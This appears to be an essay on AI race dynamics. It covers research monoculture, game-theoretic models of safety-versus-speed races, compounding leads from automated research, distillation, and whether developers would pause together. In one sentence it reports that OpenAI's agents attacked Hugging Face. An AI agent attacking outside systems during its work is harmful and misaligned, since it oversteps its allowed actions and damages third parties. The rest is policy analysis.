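Automating research could make AI developers more alike. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that when programmers use AI assistants, the choices they leave to the AI converge on common defaults. The choices they still made themselves, including their overall strategies, stayed varied. As AI developers hand over more decisions, more of their choices could converge if their models have similar preferences.

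This could happen even if the AI gave better advice than people do. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. They prove that each firm may do best to use the algorithm whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they both used their own rankings. When both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm ranked the candidates independently, it might find a better one whom the algorithm had ranked too low.

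In AI research, ideas would take the place of job candidates. Companies that asked similar models what to try next would test many of the same ideas and overlook the same others, including ideas about safety. The comparison isn't exact, because two companies can use the same idea but can't hire the same person. Kleinberg and Raghavan also study the average quality of hires, not the chance of a catastrophe, and they assume that both firms use the same algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the possible losses in a hiring market of this kind and concludes that the losses don't seem to pose a grave risk there.

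A shared tool can also cause several failures at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes how Amazon required most of its engineers to use its coding agent, Kiro, and its online shop then broke down several times within days in March 2026. Internal documents linked the trouble to AI-assisted changes, but Amazon publicly disputed this. The company had also cut many jobs, so the tool may not have been the main cause.

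AI developers are also connected because they pay to use rivals' models and hire one another's researchers. Distillation can pass a stronger model's defects on to the models that learn from it, according to *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026). METR has examined both Anthropic's research and OpenAI's July incident, so problems that its methods miss could go undiscovered at both companies. But a shared evaluator may also recognise at one company a problem it has already seen at another.

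Even a small chance of a shared flaw can remove nearly all the protection against every developer failing together, while leaving most of the extra risk that comes from having four separate attempts. Suppose the four developers still have a 5% risk each, but 2% of the time a hidden flaw makes all of them fail, and the rest of each developer's risk comes from its own independent mistakes. The chance that all four fail is then about 2%, more than 3,000 times as high as with full independence. The chance that at least one fails is 13.5%, compared with 18.5% under full independence.

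The real developers are probably in this intermediate position. They train their models in similar ways and mostly use similar oversight methods, but each runs its own systems and decides for itself when to go ahead. If so, the present mix of strategies does little to lower the chance of a catastrophe. Differences in deadlines or public statements don't change this, but differences in oversight could, because one company's monitoring might catch what another's misses. The developers could test that with fairly little effort by running each company's monitoring system on records of the others' past incidents and counting how many incidents every system missed.

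## Does a mix of strategies make the race more intense?

The examples so far mostly assumed that each developer had a fixed 5% chance of causing a disaster. But a developer chooses how careful to be, and its choice may depend on how close its rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that choice.

### Trading safety for speed

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

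Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose the top two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the follower then gets 1 − *e*. The follower is indifferent when

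$$s - \Delta = s(1-e), \quad \text{which gives} \quad s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

If the leader were any safer than this, the follower would overtake it. If the leader were less safe, it would be taking an unnecessary risk. Safety can't exceed 1, so the leader chooses min(1, Δ/*e*). Armstrong and colleagues give this result without the algebra. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager get the same formula as a limiting case of a more general model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023).

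With *e* = 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.8, the follower could win with a level just under 0.6, which is better than the 0.4 it would get by losing. With a gap of 0.4, the leader can sustain a level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. The leader's safety therefore rises and falls with the size of its lead, even though nobody's attitude to risk has changed.

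Enmity matters as much as the gap. If *e* were 0.2, a gap of 0.2 would be enough for complete safety. *e* is probably lower between two American companies that hire each other's researchers than when a company sees its rival as serving a hostile state. Amodei fears that the technology may end up with authoritarian powers if companies like Anthropic don't build it.

More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and *e* is 0.5, the average gap between the top two falls from a third with two teams to a fifth with four, and the chance of disaster rises from 42% to 61%. But the model draws every team's capability from the same range. A startup with a hundredth of Google's compute hardly affects Google's lead until the startup has an idea that brings it near the front.

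In this model, a mix of strategies makes the race less intense if the strategies produce different speeds, and more intense if they all produce about the same capability.

The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which is too optimistic. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though OpenAI had not won the race. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, the race becomes more dangerous, because each team bears the full burden of its own caution while its rival shares the benefit. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's and *e* is 0.5, teams that don't know anyone's capability choose a safety level a quarter lower than when only the winner's precautions matter, unless they were already at the maximum.

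### What the teams know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising claim is that information makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with *e* = 0.5:

| What each team knows | Capabilities from 0 to 1 | Capabilities from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 19% |
| Both teams' | 42% | 23% |

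In both columns, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, but the order of the other two rows differs. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner takes risks only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are known, the leader takes risks if the two are close, even if both teams are strong. As the range of capabilities widens, both teams are less likely to be weak, and the risk from two weak teams falls faster than the risk from a close race. Learning about a rival can therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on that range.

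In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI teams were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities because nobody knew which approach would work. That no longer accurately describes companies that test every new model on dozens of benchmarks.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. They add a measure of "decisiveness", which is how strongly a small lead affects the chance of winning. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot, so a team gains little by cutting corners. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Races are safer when each team knows both teams' capabilities than when it knows only its own, unless decisiveness is high. In the example they plot, this reverses at a decisiveness of 6, where a team with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

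### Leads that grow by themselves

Automated research could widen the gap between developers over time. A company working at twice the old pace, as METR estimates Anthropic is, gains a year's lead every year over a rival still at the old pace. If a year of old-pace progress equals 0.2 in Armstrong's units, a faster company that starts level with its rival could sustain a safety level of 0.4 after one year and 0.8 after two.

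The calculation holds only if the rival is still moving at Anthropic's old pace. If the rival has doubled its pace too, neither company gains on the other. OpenAI's scores had already begun rising faster in 2024, so part of Anthropic's doubling may only have brought it up to OpenAI's speed.

A growing lead could also make the trailing company more reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models rival states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous, as in Armstrong's model. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard deploys early while it is behind, and the risk falls if it catches up.

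Compounding makes such a gamble more tempting because the laggard's chance of winning falls with every month it waits. A developer with large data centres and a rival that is pulling away would be a capable laggard, but it is harder to say whether it would be hostile enough to gamble. Commercial rivals presumably prefer a competitor's success to a catastrophe, which keeps *e* below 1, but we can't tell from the model how hostile a real company would have to be to gamble.

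Some experimental evidence suggests that people take risks when they fear falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but built up a risk that was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' choices depended on what their opponent did, their fear of falling behind and their own taste for risk. However, participants bore the risk of their own unsafe choices, and a company that shares the damage with everyone else has even less reason to be careful.

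Compounding can also increase decisiveness. If a small lead in research agents becomes a large lead in models a year later, being slightly ahead today matters much more than it used to. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, greater decisiveness generally raises the risk, even if the developers are no closer together than before. I think this effect is a better reason to worry about automated research than the size of any company's current lead.

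### What closes a gap

A lead grows only if the rival can't copy the leader's advances. One way to copy them is distillation, which requires only the model's outputs from the leader. If the leader's model is good at research, a distilled copy may be too, so the follower can gain some of the leader's ability to speed up research without developing it independently.

A rival that distills the leader's models stays behind by a roughly constant amount of time, because it has to wait for outputs it can use. Suppose the leader uses a new model internally for three months before release, and the rival needs another three months to copy it. The copy is then six months behind. If the leader doubles its pace, those six months contain what used to be a year's worth of progress. Distillation therefore stops the lead from growing without limit, but the gap in capability still widens when the leader speeds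 up. Distillation also gives the leader a reason to keep its best models internal for longer.

This applies to Chinese developers as much as to American ones, but a shrinking gap doesn't prove that a developer used distillation. A Chinese developer may have found better methods, bought more chips or learned from published papers. An investigator would need the developer's training records to tell these causes apart, because the finished model's scores look the same whatever the cause.

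Leaks, publication and staff moves spread methods rather than outputs, so a rival can benefit from them before the leader releases anything.

Leads have not compounded for long so far, since the median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index has been about seven weeks. This could be because companies copy each other or because several are speeding up independently. The index includes only public models, so it would not show a lead that a company was building internally.

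### Are the strategies converging?

Google's agents control some of its experimental compute, and AI writes a share of its code. Both are better evidence of convergence than Google's change of message between October and November, which was mainly a change in wording.

The new startups are evidence that more people want to automate research, and they also show that investors will fund it. Recursive Superintelligence and Discovery Loop chose the same goal as OpenAI, which makes developers' aims more alike, but they may use quite different methods.

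Anthropic's redactions are stronger evidence that it thinks its rivals work in similar ways, because details of its methods could speed up only a rival whose own methods are similar enough to use them. Anthropic may simply be cautious, and some engineering lessons help almost any AI company. Still, a company that believed its methods were very different from its rivals' would have less reason to redact them.

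Precautions can spread too. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. When Amodei promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, Altman said within a day that OpenAI would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Anthropic's version includes desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish findings. This is a real case of one developer's policy influencing another's, although a promise is much easier to match than a delay.

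If developers converge in capability, they could also lose a possible bargain. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. The pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards for being first are high, it works only if the gap between leader and laggard is within a certain range. A laggard that could get the same discoveries through distillation or hiring would also have little reason to keep the pact.

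### Would each developer slow down if the others did?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the developers this way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies the same dilemma behind arguments for racing but rejects that framing, arguing that racing raises the risks for everyone and makes the opponent more likely to race, so it may not be in a country's own interest.

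In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a promise to slow down has no effect, since both sides will break it. The alternative is an assurance game, in which each company would slow down if it were sure the other would, and races only because it isn't sure. Neither company there wants to break the promise once it trusts the other to keep it.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that the level of risk can turn one game into the other. Suppose another month of development would permanently raise a company's profits by 3% and carry a 1% chance of a disaster that ends them. The company should continue even if its rival has stopped. If the chance of disaster is 5%, it should stop, provided its rival stops too. If the rival continues, the disaster is just as likely, so a company that stops alone gives up the profit without becoming any safer.

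In their second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The risk depends on how far the better model is ahead of safety research. The firms can race at full speed, or "pace" themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a share of full speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the rate of disaster from racing is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms can't sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, it doesn't make sense for both firms always to race. Between these two thresholds, both racing and pacing are stable.

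In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is a half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The danger is 0.9, which puts the firms in the middle range. Two tied firms that start level with safety research each get a payoff of 0.400 if they pace together and 0.345 if they race. But if a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival never slows, the firm gets 0.340 instead of the 0.345 it would get by racing. That 1.5% loss is enough to keep both firms racing, even though both would prefer to pace together.

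The developers' public statements fit the assurance game better. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said, and Amodei agreed. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says each company faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signatories. In September Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier, and Musk wrote "Dario is right."

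Statements like these are weak evidence, though, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want everyone to slow down. It would even have a reason to promise to slow down itself, so that its rivals slowed while it carried on. Anthropic's offer of a verifiable pause is stronger evidence than a general endorsement, since a company that planned to cheat should dislike verification. Letting evaluators into the company is better evidence still, if they can see how fast the research is going as well as how safely it is done.

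Other statements, such as Pachocki's and Kavukcuoglu's remarks about staying at the frontier, sound more like those of a company that wants to win. They don't refute the conditional offers, because when racing and pacing are both stable, a company that would prefer to slow down still races if it expects the others to race. The public evidence therefore fits an assurance game somewhat better, but doesn't rule out that some developers are in a prisoner's dilemma and others aren't.

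A mix of strategies does the most harm when firms suspect that a rival may never stop. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, studies firms in this position and finds that when trust is low enough, two firms race until disaster even if both would like to stop. A startup whose only product is self-improving AI could look like such a rival, and so could a developer in a country that hasn't joined an agreement. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead.

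An agreement can survive a rival that moves as fast as it can. In the pacing equilibrium, the firm behind always races until it catches up, while the leader waits for it. So the leaders could tolerate a fast startup as long as it slowed down when it caught up with them. They would have trouble with a startup that might overtake them and keep racing.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a larger gap makes waiting less attractive to the leader, because waiting gives up a more valuable lead. In Armstrong's model, a larger gap makes the leader more careful, because it can take precautions and still win. The results differ because Armstrong's race ends with one winner, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn money from their lead every day. AI companies are currently more like those firms, so a developer that pulls ahead through automation may well use its lead to get further ahead instead of becoming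 more careful.

Antitrust law makes it harder for companies to reassure one another. Amodei wants the US government to grant a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors can discuss safety. Constantin notes that the EU can't do the same because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. An article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages AI companies from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause.

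### Does disclosure calm rivals or spur them on?

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that its Cold War rival was slightly ahead. The Americans revived a delayed satellite project, failed in a test that December and reached orbit in January. By contrast, countries that know they are far behind in nuclear weapons have often accepted limits in return for help with civilian technology.

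Boasts that nobody can check may intensify a race more than silence or proof would. Nikita Khrushchev claimed in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to persuade the United States to give up. The Americans believed they were behind and built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. When an AI executive predicts that a model will soon build its successors but publishes no data, competitors may likewise prepare for a lead that doesn't exist.

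OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are better than boasts, but they could still spur rivals. METR's study of Anthropic would give a company that doubted automation was worth the money a reason to invest in it, and one already convinced a reason to hurry. Nothing in the study would reassure them that Anthropic would slow down.

Information about restraint has a different effect. If firms in *Racing to Ruin* can see at once whether a rival has stopped, neither goes past the point where the risk of continuing outweighs the gain from being alone at the front. If they find out too slowly, they may race forever. The same problem arises in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a firm's true capability stays hidden while its model is internal and is revealed only when the firm deploys it. A rival that could see only public models would have missed Anthropic's Model 2, for example. The longer the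 delay, the bigger the lead a firm that cheats can build before anyone responds. When the danger is moderate, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough.

More transparency can sometimes weaken restraint, because faster detection also means each company loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh find that when trust is moderate, somewhat better monitoring can eliminate an outcome in which both stop early, and only much faster monitoring restores it. An annual audit might therefore do less good than its cost suggests, whereas evaluators who could report a breach within days would give rivals much less reason to wait.

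Most of these models leave out a harm of secrecy because their only players are the competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. Embedded evaluators could reduce this harm by publishing how fast a company is progressing but not its methods.

Publishing the pace of progress would still carry some risk in a close race. The leader has changed often, which suggests that a small lead hasn't been very decisive so far. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open information is safer under those conditions. But if automated research makes small leads compound, publishing capability scores could become more dangerous when outsiders most need to see them.
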